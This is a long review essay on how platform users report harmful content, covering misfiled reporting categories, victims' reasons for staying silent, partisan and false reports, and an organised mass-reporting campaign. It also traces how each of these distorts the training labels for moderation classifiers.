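De Angeli, Falduti and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting non-consensual pornography*, looked for a way to report intimate images shared without consent on 45 platforms. They could not file a report at all on 36 percent of the platforms, and only 16 percent let them say precisely what had happened. On TikTok, for example, the nearest option at the time was "Pornography and nudity".

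The researchers then built a mock blog and gave 39 people a scenario in which Alex, while browsing social media, finds an intimate picture under the title "This is my ex" and realises that someone uploaded it without consent. Each participant reported a blurred image six times: twice through a menu with a correct option, twice through a menu without one, and twice by writing in an empty text box.

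With no correct option, just over half of the reports went to "Pornography and nudity" and more than a quarter to harassment or bullying. The other labels included violence, misleading information and spam. Only five reports went to "Other", so a company that looked there for missing categories would see little of this harm.

### When several categories fit

Even with the correct option added to the menu, participants chose it in only 11 of 77 reports. It was one of 47 options on the menu's second level, and to reach it they first had to click "Something else", as on Facebook at the time. In another 33 reports, they chose "sharing private images", which was under "Nudity".

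De Angeli and colleagues counted those 33 choices as partly clear, because the option refers to intimate images but not to the lack of consent. The choices were arguably quite good, since many people would take the lack of consent as implied. Counting them as correct raises accuracy from 14 to 57 percent. But the same harm would still be spread over two labels, and a classifier trained to tell those labels apart would partly learn which branch of the menu people opened first.

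Experts see the same overlap in current legal forms. For *It is unfair, and it would be unwise to expect the user*, Sekwenz, Wagner and Parkin (2025) held 12 interviews with 15 people: regulators from three EU countries, an official at a public authority, and lawyers and others who represent users. The researchers showed them diagrams of Facebook's and TikTok's reporting flows from May 2024, including the text a user must read at each step. The experts found that the legal categories overlapped with one another and with the platforms' own rules. Several thought the legal route took longer, and one called it "wildly ambitious" to expect users to know the law.

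Sekwenz and colleagues suggest that users may settle for the first option that seems good enough. In the 20 interviews that Das NETTZ conducted alongside its survey, many people did this, and the first categories offered often fit the case. The order of the options can therefore affect the label even when nobody makes an obvious mistake.

The expert study did not include ordinary users, so it is evidence of where professionals expect people to struggle. The researchers had also drawn the diagrams to bring out legal difficulties, which may have steered the discussion. The most telling result is that none of the experts, including the regulators, knew that Facebook used different legal reporting screens in different EU countries. A company that pooled reports from those screens would be mixing answers to different questions.

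### Legal and unfamiliar wording

EU DisinfoLab's *Your report is important to us*, published in February 2026, describes the reporting screens on Meta's platforms. A user who wants to report illegal content first sees a long list of categories such as hate speech, harassment and bullying. All of these can cover crimes, but choosing one files a report only under Meta's own rules. The user has to scroll down to find the option for illegal content. That option opens a web form that requires extensive information about the law in question, and where Meta may ask whether the user would rather report a breach of its rules.

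The menu lists "harassment", which describes what happened, alongside "illegal content", which indicates the set of rules the user wants the company to apply. Someone who has received an illegal threat could truthfully choose either, and most people will reach "harassment" first.

HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) found similar problems on five platforms. HateAid, which supports people affected by digital violence in Germany, needed five clicks to report an illegal threat on Facebook as a breach of the platform's rules, but at least 15 to report it as a breach of the law. YouTube made users confirm several times that they meant to make a legal report. X asked them to name the "territory" whose law the post broke, and offered both individual EU countries and the EU itself. HateAid argues that tired users may quit or pick the wrong category without noticing, though its project did not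 measure how often this happens.

TikTok partly addresses this problem by offering a category for users who are unsure. *How to Report Illegal Content in Videos on the TikTok App* (2025), a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells users to choose the best-fitting category, or "Other illegal content" if they aren't sure. Reports in that category are better for a training set than guesses because engineers can leave them out or ask a reviewer to sort them. Meta's promise to stop requiring a written legal explanation in the EU should also help, but users will still have to pick from a list.

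Professional interface designers find these forms hard too. For *Prototyping Compliance*, Sekwenz, Simons and Wundsam (2025) ran a 90-minute workshop with nine designers in December 2024. The designers played either a worried father or a lawyer who reports illegal content professionally, and used screens modelled on Facebook's to report an illegal product and hate speech against LGBTQ+ people. They criticised the buried report option, the legal jargon, the lack of feedback and having the same path for beginners and professionals. One said the system seemed to be "talking to a lawyer, not a person who's just been harmed". They were also unsure how to choose a category, because the screens didn't clearly explain options such as "hate crime" and "intellectual property violation".

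Nine people playing roles can't show how often users choose wrongly. But none of them was more than "somewhat familiar" with the Digital Services Act, so they are probably reasonably representative of the public in their knowledge of the law.

Legal wording probably leaves companies with few labels based on the law. Stieffatre, in *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*, cites a European Commission figure that platforms made 99 percent of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, rather than to remove content reported as illegal. That figure doesn't separate out the choices users made on reporting forms.

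### When users learn which category works

Some users know which category describes the harm but have a good reason to choose another. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested this on X. They generated nude images of five fictional women, used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that the faces matched no real person, and posted each image ten times from new accounts. They then reported 25 of the 50 posts under X's policy on non-consensual nudity and the other 25 as copyright infringement.

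In both kinds of report, the sender stated that they did not consent to the post and wanted it removed immediately. The nudity reports also included the sentence "This is a photo of me", and the copyright reports included a claim to own the photo and some further legal text. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. During the three-week study, it removed none of the 25 images reported as non-consensual nudity and did not penalize or notify the accounts that had posted them.

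X took down all the copies of each image within minutes of one another, so it may have made about five decisions instead of 25 independent ones. The accounts were also new, and their posts averaged about eight views, so X might have treated a widely seen image differently. Neither point is nearly enough to explain a split of 25 to none. Li and colleagues attribute the split to US copyright law, which obliges platforms to act on a valid notice, whereas the nudity policy was X's own.

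A victim who hears about this result has good reason to file a copyright claim if she can. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Law of One's Own*, call copyright law one of the most powerful tools for getting such images removed, although legislators designed it for a different purpose. But her successful report would be labeled "copyright infringement", which doesn't identify the image as sexual abuse. The audit can't show whether X reviewed the nudity reports. If X reviewed them and decided to leave the images up, it could have recorded 25 examples of abuse as "not harmful". If nobody looked at the reports, X gained no labels from them.

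Copyright claims also skew toward selfies, because the copyright normally belongs to whoever took the picture. A woman can claim it for a selfie but usually not for a photograph that an ex-partner took. If a company managed to recover abuse labels from its copyright claims, selfies would be overrepresented among them.

A test on Facebook gives weaker evidence of the same incentive. Das NETTZ recounts that Maldita, a Spanish nonprofit, reported 58 illegal posts through the legal channel. Meta removed 6.8 percent of the posts reported that way, compared with 17 percent of those flagged as breaches of its own rules. With so few posts, chance could explain the gap. Neither test shows how many ordinary users switch categories, only that some would have reason to.

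The situation on X may have changed since the audit. According to Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, since May 2026 platforms have had to provide a clear way to report such images and to remove verified ones, along with identical copies, within 48 hours of a report. That gives victims less reason to present abuse as a copyright dispute.

### What misfiled reports do to a training set

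Suppose a platform receives 1,000 reports: 100 of intimate images shared without consent, 400 of ordinary pornography and 500 of harassment. People reporting the intimate images choose categories in the same proportions as the participants in De Angeli and colleagues' experiment who had a correct option. For simplicity, everyone else chooses the correct category. The company then uses each chosen category as the training label.

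| What happened | Filed as "intimate images without consent" | Filed as "nudity" | Filed as "harassment" | Filed as something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate image shared without consent | 14 | 55 | 13 | 18 | 100 |
| Ordinary pornography | 0 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Harassment | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Total in each category | 14 | 455 | 513 | 18 | 1,000 |

Eighty-six percent of the company's examples of intimate images shared without consent are filed under other categories. Most are in the nudity class, where they make up 12 percent of the examples. A classifier trained to separate nonconsensual intimate images from everything else will learn from 14 of these images labeled as the harm for every 86 labeled as something else. Collecting more reports won't help, because ten times as many would give 140 correct labels and 860 wrong ones.

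Small categories are also easily contaminated by large ones. Suppose that 2 percent of the people reporting harassment choose "intimate images without consent", perhaps because someone has threatened to post a picture of them. That adds ten reports to the 14 already there, so 42 percent of the category is now mislabeled, while the harassment class barely changes.

The 14 percent comes from 39 people, mostly young adults, who each used the menu at most twice and were not reporting harm they had experienced. Counting "sharing private images" as correct would greatly reduce the number of reports counted as misfiled. So would a better menu, since simpler categories roughly doubled correct filing in Ofcom's trial. None of these studies tracked misfiled reports into a real training set, so the table shows what would happen if a company trusted the categories, but not how many companies do.

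### Why services ask for a category anyway

A category lets a company route a report before anyone has read it. A suicide threat needs a different team from a counterfeit handbag, and within minutes if possible. Even if some users choose the wrong category, routing this way is probably safer than making every urgent report wait for a first reader.

Companies also need categories to meet legal duties. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish how many illegal content notices they receive of each type. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, lists terrorism as the subject of 26 notices in the second half of 2025, or 22 percent of the total. The 48-hour limit for intimate images in the US is also easier to meet if the company can identify those reports immediately. The law also creates some of the burden on users. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *How can I report to platforms?*, a legal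 notice should explain why the user believes the content is illegal. A report under platform rules usually has to name the rule the user thinks was broken.

For training purposes, the best argument for requiring a category is that the user may know something the content doesn't show. The same intimate picture can be legal or abusive depending on whether the person in it agreed to its publication. If she chooses "shared without my consent", her choice may be the company's only evidence of the harm.

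Replacing the menu with a text box wouldn't solve the problem, though it would lose less information than one might expect. When participants in De Angeli and colleagues' study described the abuse in their own words, 22 of 77 reports mentioned both the intimate image and the lack of consent, twice as many as when they used the menu with a correct option. The text box had a statistically significant advantage only on the first attempt. Most written reports still left out at least one of the two facts, and participants liked writing them much less than using a menu. Other designs have people start by describing what happened instead of choosing which rule someone broke.

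### When a reviewer can correct the category

Human review can correct a wrong category if the harm is visible in the content and the reviewer is free to choose a different label. For example, a reviewer can see that a video reported as spam shows a beating. Automattic seems to give its staff this freedom. Its *EU Notices of Illegal Content* says staff check every notice for accuracy and validity before deciding what to do. The company also records whether it acted because the content broke its own guidelines or because it was unlawful, so its reviewers are not confined to the user's legal claim. But Tumblr's figures imply only about 120 notices in six months, and a platform that receives millions can't easily give each one the same attention.

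Reviewers can't make that correction if the category the user chose limits which rules they check, as it did under Germany's 2018 law. The X audit is consistent with the same practice, since a reviewer free to consider the whole case could have noticed that the woman asking for the picture's removal was naked in it.

A reviewer may correctly reject a report because the photograph does not break the nudity rule, even though it is harmful for another reason. If engineers save that decision as "not harmful", it becomes a false training label. This matters particularly on a platform like X, which allows consensual adult nudity. A reviewer there could reasonably reject the reports of all 55 intimate images in the table that users filed under "nudity".

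Reviewers may also apply a rule the user did not choose. HateAid's lawyers checked each post before reporting it as illegal, yet the share that Facebook removed after a first report fell from 65 percent in 2024 to 41 percent in 2025. Meta loosened its own rules in January 2025, but that should not have affected decisions about illegal posts. HateAid does not present its sample as representative, and the posts differed between the two years. But HateAid found that Facebook had left up insults and threats comparable to ones it had removed the year before. If Meta's rules influenced those decisions, a label that appears to record whether a post is illegal may partly record whether Meta allowed it at the time.

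Some reports never reach a reviewer who could correct any errors. Integrity Institute's *Public Comment on Non Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation* (2026), a submission to Meta's Oversight Board, describes a case in which several users correctly identified content as non-consensual AI-generated impersonation and reported it repeatedly. One of them also appealed, but no human at Meta reviewed any of the reports.

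## How do distress and fear decide which harms are reported?

The category step affects only people who have already decided to report. Many victims never make that decision, because they can't face the message again, are ashamed of it, fear the person who sent it, or don't yet see it as abuse. These barriers reduce reports of some harms far more than others, since hardly anyone is ashamed of receiving spam or afraid of the spammer.

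Most of the evidence comes from surveys in which children and teenagers describe what they did after sexual contact, blackmail or bullying. It gives a fair idea of which reports are missing, but none of it shows how their absence affects a trained classifier.

### Why victims stay silent

Reporting a message usually means opening it again. According to PEN America, few reporting systems account for coordinated or repeated harassment, so targets may have to report hundreds of messages one at a time. At 30 seconds each, reporting 200 threats would take an hour and 40 minutes. If a woman stops after ten, 95 percent of the threats against her go unreported. Claudia Lo, a design and moderation researcher at Wikimedia, told PEN America that using these systems makes people feel more helpless. Interviews can't show how many people give up because they feel this way.

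Delay can also make reporting impossible. *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) notes that some services delete messages automatically, often seconds or minutes after the recipient reads them. Someone who needs a day to face such a message has nothing left to report. Levy worked at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and Robinson at the intelligence agency GCHQ, though their paper is not government policy. They cite children's charities, including the NSPCC, which say that victims of online sexual abuse are likely to be embarrassed and to fear the abuser, the police, and what their friends and family will think.

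Surveys support much of that list. *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), from the US child protection nonprofit Thorn, surveyed 1,003 children aged 9 to 17 in late 2025. About 27 percent had had an online sexual interaction, such as receiving sexual messages or a request for a nude picture. One in five of those children did not seek support from anyone. Of these, 45 percent said they were embarrassed and worried about being judged, 32 percent feared trouble with their family, and 22 percent felt at least partly to blame. This group probably contained only about 50 children, and the question was about seeking support from anyone, not just about reporting to a platform. But their fear of judgment was realistic, since about a third of all the children surveyed put most or all of the blame on the person pictured when a nude picture gets out.

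Fear of retaliation can be realistic too. Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025) covers 285 people aged 13 to 20 who, as minors, had received threats to expose a sexual image of them. Just over a third knew the offender offline. In that group, 24 percent said the offender went on to spread the image or their personal information, about four times the rate among victims who knew the offender only online. Another 9 percent mentioned physical intimidation or harm. The survey doesn't show whether reporting made offenders more likely to act, but victims have good reason to avoid that risk.

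A promise of anonymity offers limited protection when only one person received the message. The sender can guess who reported it, even if the platform withholds the reporter's name.

Some victims also depend on the offender. Among those who knew the offender offline, 36 percent said the offender wanted them to stay in or return to a relationship, compared with 19 percent of those who knew the offender only online. Unlike reporting a stranger, reporting a boyfriend may end a teenager's relationship and some of their friendships.

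Children may also worry about losing their account. Nearly half of the children in Thorn's 2025 survey had used a platform before reaching its minimum age, most often by giving a false age. Of these children, 41 percent had experienced an online sexual interaction, compared with 13 percent of the others. So the children with the most to report have often broken the platform's rules themselves. But only 14 percent of those who told nobody said they were worried about losing access to a platform, so this worry seems to matter less than shame.

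Other victims have not yet experienced anything they would call abuse. Levy and Robinson note that a child may not recognise grooming, in which an offender builds trust to exploit them, until it has done serious harm. The extortion survey suggests how long recognition can take. Of the victims who had knowingly shared the image, 29 percent of those who knew the offender only online received the first threat within a day, compared with 7 percent of those who knew the offender offline. Before the threat, many of these victims would have seen only a conversation with someone they trusted.

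Finally, many people expect a report to achieve nothing. Research Live's *One in six young people flag harmful content online* gives Ofcom figures from 2022 for people aged 13 to 24. It found that 17 percent had reported the potentially harmful content they saw, and about a fifth thought reporting wouldn't make a difference. People learn this partly from experience, so a platform that keeps rejecting reports of one kind of harm will probably receive fewer of them, whether or not the rejections were right.

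### Blocking instead of reporting

Children who don't report someone have often blocked them instead. In Thorn's 2025 survey, 75 percent of those who had had an online sexual interaction blocked the other person and 53 percent reported them, so at least 22 percent blocked without reporting. Blocking was also the most common response among Instagram's users in 2021, and Thorn has found the same preference for blocking every year since 2020.

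The children's explanations are practical. A 10-year-old girl said that reporting might do nothing for her, but blocking would stop the person from contacting her again. A 14-year-old boy said that reporting someone makes you a snitch. So some children risk social disapproval by reporting, even when they have no reason to be afraid.

Knowing how to report also affects which harms are reported. Internet Matters, a UK online safety organisation, surveyed 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 for *Understanding & improving how children report online harm* (2025). Among those who used Instagram, 82 percent knew how to block someone and 67 percent knew how to report. Across all platforms, 36 percent of the children who had encountered harm online had ever reported it.

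The 53 percent in Thorn's survey may be too high. Thorn recruited children through their parents, who had to consent, and acknowledges that children in restrictive or unsupportive homes were less likely to take part. Those children have the most reason to fear trouble at home. People also tend to overstate how much they report, as Ofcom's trial showed.

Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) shows how large the gap might be between intending to report and reporting. Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 about fake nude images of real people made with AI or similar technology. Of those who had never been victims, 57 percent said they would report the offender to the platform. Of the 82 who had been victims, 35 percent had done so. The gap was much smaller for blocking the offender, which 56 percent of non-victims said they would do and 48 percent of victims had done.

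The 35 percent comes from only 82 victims, so it could easily be off by ten points, but that wouldn't close the 22-point gap. Part of the gap may be unrelated to distress, because Thorn asked about reporting to the platforms where the offender had shared the image, and some offenders may not have posted it anywhere.

### The effort of flagging

*Cleaning Up the Streets* (Zhang, Montague and Jhaver, 2023) gives the most detailed account of what reporting demands, based on interviews with people who report despite those demands. The 25 social media users, most of them from marginalised groups, had all flagged a post within the past month and were interviewed for 30 to 90 minutes each.

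Few interviewees consulted a platform's rules before flagging. They decided for themselves whether a post was wrong, then looked for the closest category. This was tiring because the categories were incomplete and differed between platforms. One interviewee wanted a single button with an optional comment instead. A non-binary interviewee said that women, people of color, and queer and trans people have more to flag because they regularly come across vile comments. When a platform leaves the material up, they have to flag similar posts again.

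Some interviewees responded by reporting selectively. One chose which posts to report because platforms had ignored so many reports. Another saw a post accusing a sexual assault victim of lying and thought it should come down, but didn't flag it because she expected Twitter to treat it as an opinion. In effect, she made the moderator's decision herself, and no reviewer ever saw the post. If many users do this, a platform will receive few reports that challenge its policy and might conclude that few people object to the policy.

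Several interviewees didn't want to reveal their identity when flagging, and one feared that someone with bad intentions could get a job as a moderator. Others had little or no concern about privacy. Only a minority described retaliation. One woman had received a private message calling her names, but she had also spoken out against the post, so the sender may not have known that she flagged it. Several people even wanted flags to be public, because they thought a visible count would push the platform to act.

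Zhang and colleagues recruited only people who flag, so their sample excluded anyone whom fear had stopped from flagging at all. Their results therefore don't show that retaliation is a minor problem.

### Does severity raise or lower reporting?

A more serious harm gives the victim a stronger reason to report it, but it can also bring more shame and fear. Indifference alone can explain why people don't report milder harms. In Ofcom's 2022 figures, nearly a third of those aged 13 to 17 hadn't reported potentially harmful content because they didn't think it was bad enough.

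Beyond that, a harm's severity predicts little about whether children report it. The table shows how many children in the Internet Matters survey had ever reported each of several harms, out of those who had experienced it. The middle column is a rough judgment of the child's usual position.

| Harm | Child's usual position | Ever reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual abuse or harassment by other children | Target | 59% |
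| Scams | Target | 56% |
| Bullying by strangers | Target | 55% |
| Hate speech | Target or bystander | 38% |
| Contact from strangers | Target | 35% |
| Bullying by people the child knows | Target | 31% |
| Self-harm and suicide content | Bystander | 30% |
| Blackmail, or being asked for or giving away personal information | Target | 27% |
| Violent content | Bystander | 23% |
| Misinformation | Bystander | 23% |
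| Nude or semi-nude images of another child | Bystander | 17% |

Sexual harassment and nude images of another child are both very serious, yet they are at opposite ends of the table. The share of children who reported scams is almost as high as the share who reported sexual harassment. These figures are only a rough guide to the report rate, e(x), because they count children, not incidents, and a child who encounters scams every week has had many chances to report one. The blackmail category is also too broad to show how children respond to blackmail itself.

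Whether the child is the target explains some of the pattern. All six teenagers Internet Matters spoke to in depth said they were more likely to report something that affected them, their friends or their family. A child who sees a classmate's nude picture may also fear getting into trouble for having it, or may not want to inform on the friend who sent it. But the adults in Zhang and colleagues' interviews often flagged posts to protect other people, and used blocking to protect themselves. These adults flagged posts regularly, so they may be unusually public-spirited.

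There is better evidence that reporting depends on whether the victim knows the offender. Bullying allows the closest comparison because the type of harm stays the same. Among children, 55 percent had reported bullying by strangers, but only 31 percent had reported bullying by people they knew. One 15-year-old girl suggested that children might be scared of the person finding out, for example if they went to the same school. In Thorn's 2025 survey, 67 percent of children said they would be more likely to report someone they knew only online, while 40 percent said this of someone they knew offline.

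Suppose that strangers and acquaintances each commit half of all bullying, and that children report 55 percent of the bullying by strangers and 31 percent of the bullying by acquaintances. Strangers would then account for 64 percent of the reports. Some children may tell a teacher about a classmate instead of reporting to the platform, which could be the better choice, but the platform still receives no report. The training data for a classifier built on these reports would include too few messages from classmates, which may rely on nicknames and shared history. No one in these studies tested whether the classifier would then be worse at detecting such messages.

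Internet Matters found that 54 percent of vulnerable children who had encountered harm had reported it, compared with 33 percent of other children. This result runs against the idea that the most vulnerable people report least. Internet Matters defined vulnerable children as those with special educational needs or a health condition that requires professional help. These children may have more adults around them who can help with a report, or they may have had more harmful experiences to report. Neither explanation would apply to a child whom an offender is isolating.

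### Levy and Robinson's case against relying on victims

Levy and Robinson make the strongest claim about what all this does to a classifier. They were responding to proposals that services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient can read a message, could detect child sexual abuse from metadata such as who contacts whom. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If moderators can't see messages, they can't confirm abuse from metadata alone. Nearly all the reliable training labels must then come from cases that users report.
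2. Only some victims report. They have to be mature enough to see the value of doing so, and free of the offender's influence.
3. Victims report at different stages of grooming, so some reports are much more useful than others.
4. The labels are therefore biased, and so is any model trained on them, which severely limits the types of harm it can detect.
5. Relying on reports places the burden on the most vulnerable people, and no interface design changes that.

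The first premise limits where the argument applies, because on a service that can read messages, moderators can also label abuse that automated scanning finds. Levy and Robinson favor scanning on users' devices to keep this possible under encryption, so their case against relying on reports also supports their preferred alternative.

The surveys support the claim that only some victims report, but not the emphasis on maturity. Internet Matters found similar reporting rates at all ages from 9 to 17, although it asked about online harm in general, not grooming. Influence is a better explanation, given the findings on offenders whom victims know offline.

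If most victims report only after the first threat, a classifier will learn to recognize blackmail but learn little about the friendly conversations in the weeks before it. By the time of the threat, the victim has usually sent the image, and Levy and Robinson count sending it as a harm in itself.

Biased labels could plausibly produce a biased model, but this is untested. Levy and Robinson didn't compare a classifier trained on victims' reports with one trained on other labels. How much the bias matters depends on how different the unreported cases look from the reported ones, and Levy and Robinson give no data on that.

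Their remark about interface design is only about who carries the burden, and they are right about that because even a perfect button still requires the victim to press it. The evidence doesn't support the much stronger claim that design can't change the bias. Ofcom's trial showed that a visible flag and an active prompt bring in more reports, but its participants had nothing to fear from anyone, so the trial doesn't show whether such changes would help a child who is being groomed.

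Levy and Robinson expect design to help. They propose a language model that runs on the user's phone, looks for signs of grooming, warns the potential victim and encourages them to report the conversation to a moderator. They also say that referring victims to moderators or charities must involve little friction. Such a warning could reach a child who doesn't yet recognise the abuse, which a better report button can't do. However, if the model learned what grooming looks like from past reports, its warnings would be most reliable for the kinds of grooming that victims already report.

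A shorter form and a warning could have opposite effects on the bias. Suppose that 20 percent of children groomed by a stranger report it, but only 2 percent of those groomed by a trusted adult do. A shorter form might raise these rates to 40 and 3 percent. More children in both groups would report, but cases involving a stranger would go from 10 times to about 13 times as likely to be reported as those involving a trusted adult. A warning that helped children recognise what was happening might instead raise the rates to 25 and 8 percent. That would bring in fewer reports about strangers than the shorter form, but cut the ratio to about three.

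## Who does report, and how often are the reports biased or false?

When victims stay silent, reviewers depend on whoever does report. *Bystanders and Reporters* (Quint, Theocharis and colleagues, 2026) cites survey figures from Germany, where 34 percent of the public and just over half of politically active people have reported content to a platform. About 5 percent report through outside organisations. Because people's accounts of their own reporting are unreliable, the researchers also surveyed people they knew had reported something.

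The researchers recruited survey participants through REspect!, a German organisation that accepts reports from the public about potentially illegal posts. It was the country's first "trusted flagger", a status under the Digital Services Act that gives an organisation's reports priority. From May 2024 to July 2025, people who filed a report there received a link to the survey. The researchers compared 699 of them with 1,353 members of an online panel chosen to resemble the German population.

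The reporters differed from the panel most clearly in their politics. Most reporters placed themselves near the left or liberal end of the scale, while the panel clustered around the centre. In the previous year, 84 percent of reporters had signed a petition and half had attended a protest. They were well educated, and 54 percent were men. Quint and colleagues describe them as older than the public, but their average age was 47, only a year or two above the comparison groups' averages.

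Most of the reporters were bystanders. Only 18 percent said the content had targeted them personally, while 39 percent said it targeted a group they didn't belong to. The most common reason for reporting was civic duty (35 percent), followed by advocacy for a cause (19 percent). Bystanders can only report what they can see, so their reports will add many public posts to a training set but few private messages. A small group of frequent reporters sent a disproportionate share of the reports, and their politics were more uniform than those of the other reporters.

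These reporters may not resemble the average user who flags content. Many went to REspect! because they thought platforms ignored reports, and only 5 to 11 percent of those invited each month took the survey. The political comparison is also inexact, because the reporters' scale ran from liberal to conservative and the panel's from left to right. The gap is probably too wide to come from the wording alone, but its exact size isn't reliable.

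### Bias towards one's own side

A politically lopsided group of reporters matters more if people overlook abuse of their opponents. Enock, Margetts and Bright (2026) ran five experiments in the US in 2023 to test whether people do this, described in *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*. Each experiment had 310 to 320 participants after exclusions, split about evenly between the two sides of a dispute.

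Participants read a short news article and then a feed of invented comments, each with a flag icon. The researchers asked them to flag anything they found offensive and would normally report. Twenty-four comments were abusive, such as a call to hang all supporters of a party, and 24 were mildly critical, such as a complaint that the party focuses on the wrong issues. The wording stayed the same whichever side the comments attacked. Each person saw attacks on only one side in the first four experiments and on both sides in the last.

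| Dispute | Abuse of own side flagged | Abuse of other side flagged | Criticism of own side flagged | Criticism of other side flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 50.5% | 43.8% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Vaccination | 55.3% | 49.4% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Climate change | 56.5% | 48.6% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Abortion, one side attacked | 65.4% | 53.7% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Abortion, both sides attacked | 60.4% | 56.6% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

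Participants favoured their own side when flagging comments in every experiment. Enock and colleagues put this bias at 17 to 63 percent for abuse, but those figures compare odds, which exaggerate differences when flagging rates are near 50 percent. Participants flagged 7 to 22 percent more of the abuse when it targeted their own side, and they still flagged around half of the abuse aimed at their opponents.

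The bias was much stronger for comments that did not deserve a report. In the first four experiments, people flagged mild criticism of their own side about four to nine times as often as mild criticism of the other side. They rarely flagged either, but criticism is presumably far more common than abuse on real platforms. Suppose someone reads 100 abusive and 2,000 critical comments about each side and flags them at the rates in the climate experiment. They would report about 57 abusive and 92 critical comments about their own side, so 62 percent of those reports would be false. They would report about 49 abusive and 10 critical comments about the other side, so 17 percent of those would be false.

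Reviewers can reject the reports of criticism, and the loss of abuse reports may be modest. If 80 percent of reporters belonged to one side and everyone saw the same comments, then at the climate rates a typical reader would flag 55 percent of the abuse aimed at the majority and 50 percent of the abuse aimed at the minority. That gap is much smaller than the one Internet Matters found between bullying by strangers and bullying by people a child knows. If partisans mostly see attacks on their own side, that could skew the reports more than bias in what they choose to flag.

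Neither the left nor the right was consistently more biased. In the party experiment, Republicans flagged 54.9 percent of the abuse aimed at their own side and 41.8 percent of the abuse aimed at Democrats, while Democrats flagged the two at almost equal rates. But when people saw attacks on both sides of the abortion dispute, supporters of abortion rights favoured their own side when flagging abuse, and opponents did so when flagging criticism. Showing people attacks on both sides also reduced the overall gap for abuse from about 12 percentage points to four.

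The experiments did not test whether people are more lenient toward an author from their own side, since the researchers varied only the target and the comments had no usernames. The flagging rates are far above those in Ofcom's trial, probably because Enock and colleagues told participants to look for things to report. The abuse was also blatant, and partisanship might have more influence on comments that could reasonably count as either abuse or criticism, where a classifier needs the most help.

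### Why people report posts that are not false news

Partisanship is only one source of false reports. In *Listen to What They Say* (Etienne and Çelebi, 2023), two Meta employees examined 8,975 items that users in France, the UK and the US had reported as "false news" on Facebook and Instagram in June 2020. They labelled each item themselves and checked their labels against the decisions of fact-checkers and moderators. They inferred four motives for reporting from the content and comments: to get false news removed, to annoy the person who posted it, to report some other violation, or to draw attention to a troubling situation.

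| Share of reported items | What the item contained | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | False news confirmed by fact-checkers | The user reported it correctly |
| 35% | A questionable claim that fact-checkers had not confirmed as false | The user had honest doubts, or didn't know what fact-checkers look for |
| 20% | A different problem, such as a scam, nudity or violence | The user chose the wrong category |
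| 3% | Borderline material | Unclear |
| 34% | Mostly opinions, or posts with no factual claim, such as gym selfies and photos of couples | The user disliked the post or wanted to annoy its author |

Etienne and Çelebi say their analysis explains 55 percent of the inaccuracy. That figure is the sum of the 35 and 20 percent in the table, which are shares of all reported items. The same reports make up about 59 percent of the items that fact-checkers had not confirmed. The researchers attribute these reports to confusion about rules and categories, not to frivolous or hostile users.

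The proportion of good reports therefore depends on the standard. Only 7 percent of reports led to confirmed false news, but 62 percent concerned something a moderator or fact-checker might want to see. The first figure is too low because fact-checkers had not reviewed every item, and the second is probably too high because Etienne and Çelebi assumed good faith whenever a post contained a disputable claim. They could not tell a user who doubted a claim from one who believed it and wanted it removed.

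The sample included 185 Facebook posts in which people issued warnings or accused someone of wrongdoing, sometimes with screenshots of racist messages. When such a post asked readers to report the offender, they often reported the post itself. This mistake could be especially harmful in training data, because if a reviewer then removed the post, a classifier could learn to treat a victim's complaint as the offence.

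Etienne and Çelebi also trained a classifier to sort the reported Instagram items into questionable claims, misfiled violations, irrelevant posts and everything else. Its ten inputs were based on the reports each item had received under categories such as "spam", "hate speech" and "I don't like it", not on the posts themselves. Its F1 score was 0.56 for questionable claims and 0.63 for misfiled violations. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the right items and raises few false alarms.

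Scores were higher in some countries, reaching 0.84 for misfiled violations in France. But scams and spam made up 58 percent of the French Instagram sample, so a classifier that called every item a misfiled violation would have scored at least 0.73. The test set also had only about 450 items across all three countries. The mix of categories seems to carry some information about why people reported a post, but too little to replace a reviewer.

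The raw number of reports can mislead too. The researchers drew their US Instagram sample from about 83 million reports, which covered around 170,000 distinct items, an average of roughly 500 each. Forty-three Instagram users had each filed more than 1,000 reports in 90 days. Heavy reporters can still be accurate. One of them filed 1,175 reports about 37 items. Ten of those items were in the sample, and fact-checkers had confirmed eight as false. Etienne and Çelebi recommend giving more weight to users with a good record, although the regular reporters whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed had mixed views about giving some people's flags priority.

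### Organised mass reporting

Some groups file false reports to silence people. On 31 August 2020, Facebook suspended 453 Facebook accounts, 107 Instagram accounts, 103 pages and 78 groups that it traced to people in Pakistan. *Reporting for Duty* (Grossman, Ewald and colleagues, 2020) analysed part of this network for the Stanford Internet Observatory. The network's organisers urged followers to report critics of Islam, critics of Pakistan's government and military, and members of the Ahmadi religious minority.

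Small private groups chose the targets, and their administrators passed the lists to larger public groups. A post could name up to 80 profiles and link directly to Facebook's reporting page for each. Some groups required every member to have at least two fake accounts and to use only those for reporting. Members often reported targets for hate speech or for being fake accounts.

The network also used Auto Reporter, a browser extension with more than 2,000 users. A user pasted in a list of links, and the extension reported them one after another. It paused for a minute after every ten reports, presumably to avoid Facebook's attention.

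The organisers boasted of more than 200 successes. Grossman and colleagues found that 208 targeted accounts were no longer online, but could not establish that the reports were the cause. Many of the accounts had deliberately insulting fake names, which broke Facebook's rules anyway, and the account of a prominent human rights activist whom the network had reported was still online. The case is therefore good evidence of how a campaign works, but not of how often one succeeds or whether its reports become training labels.

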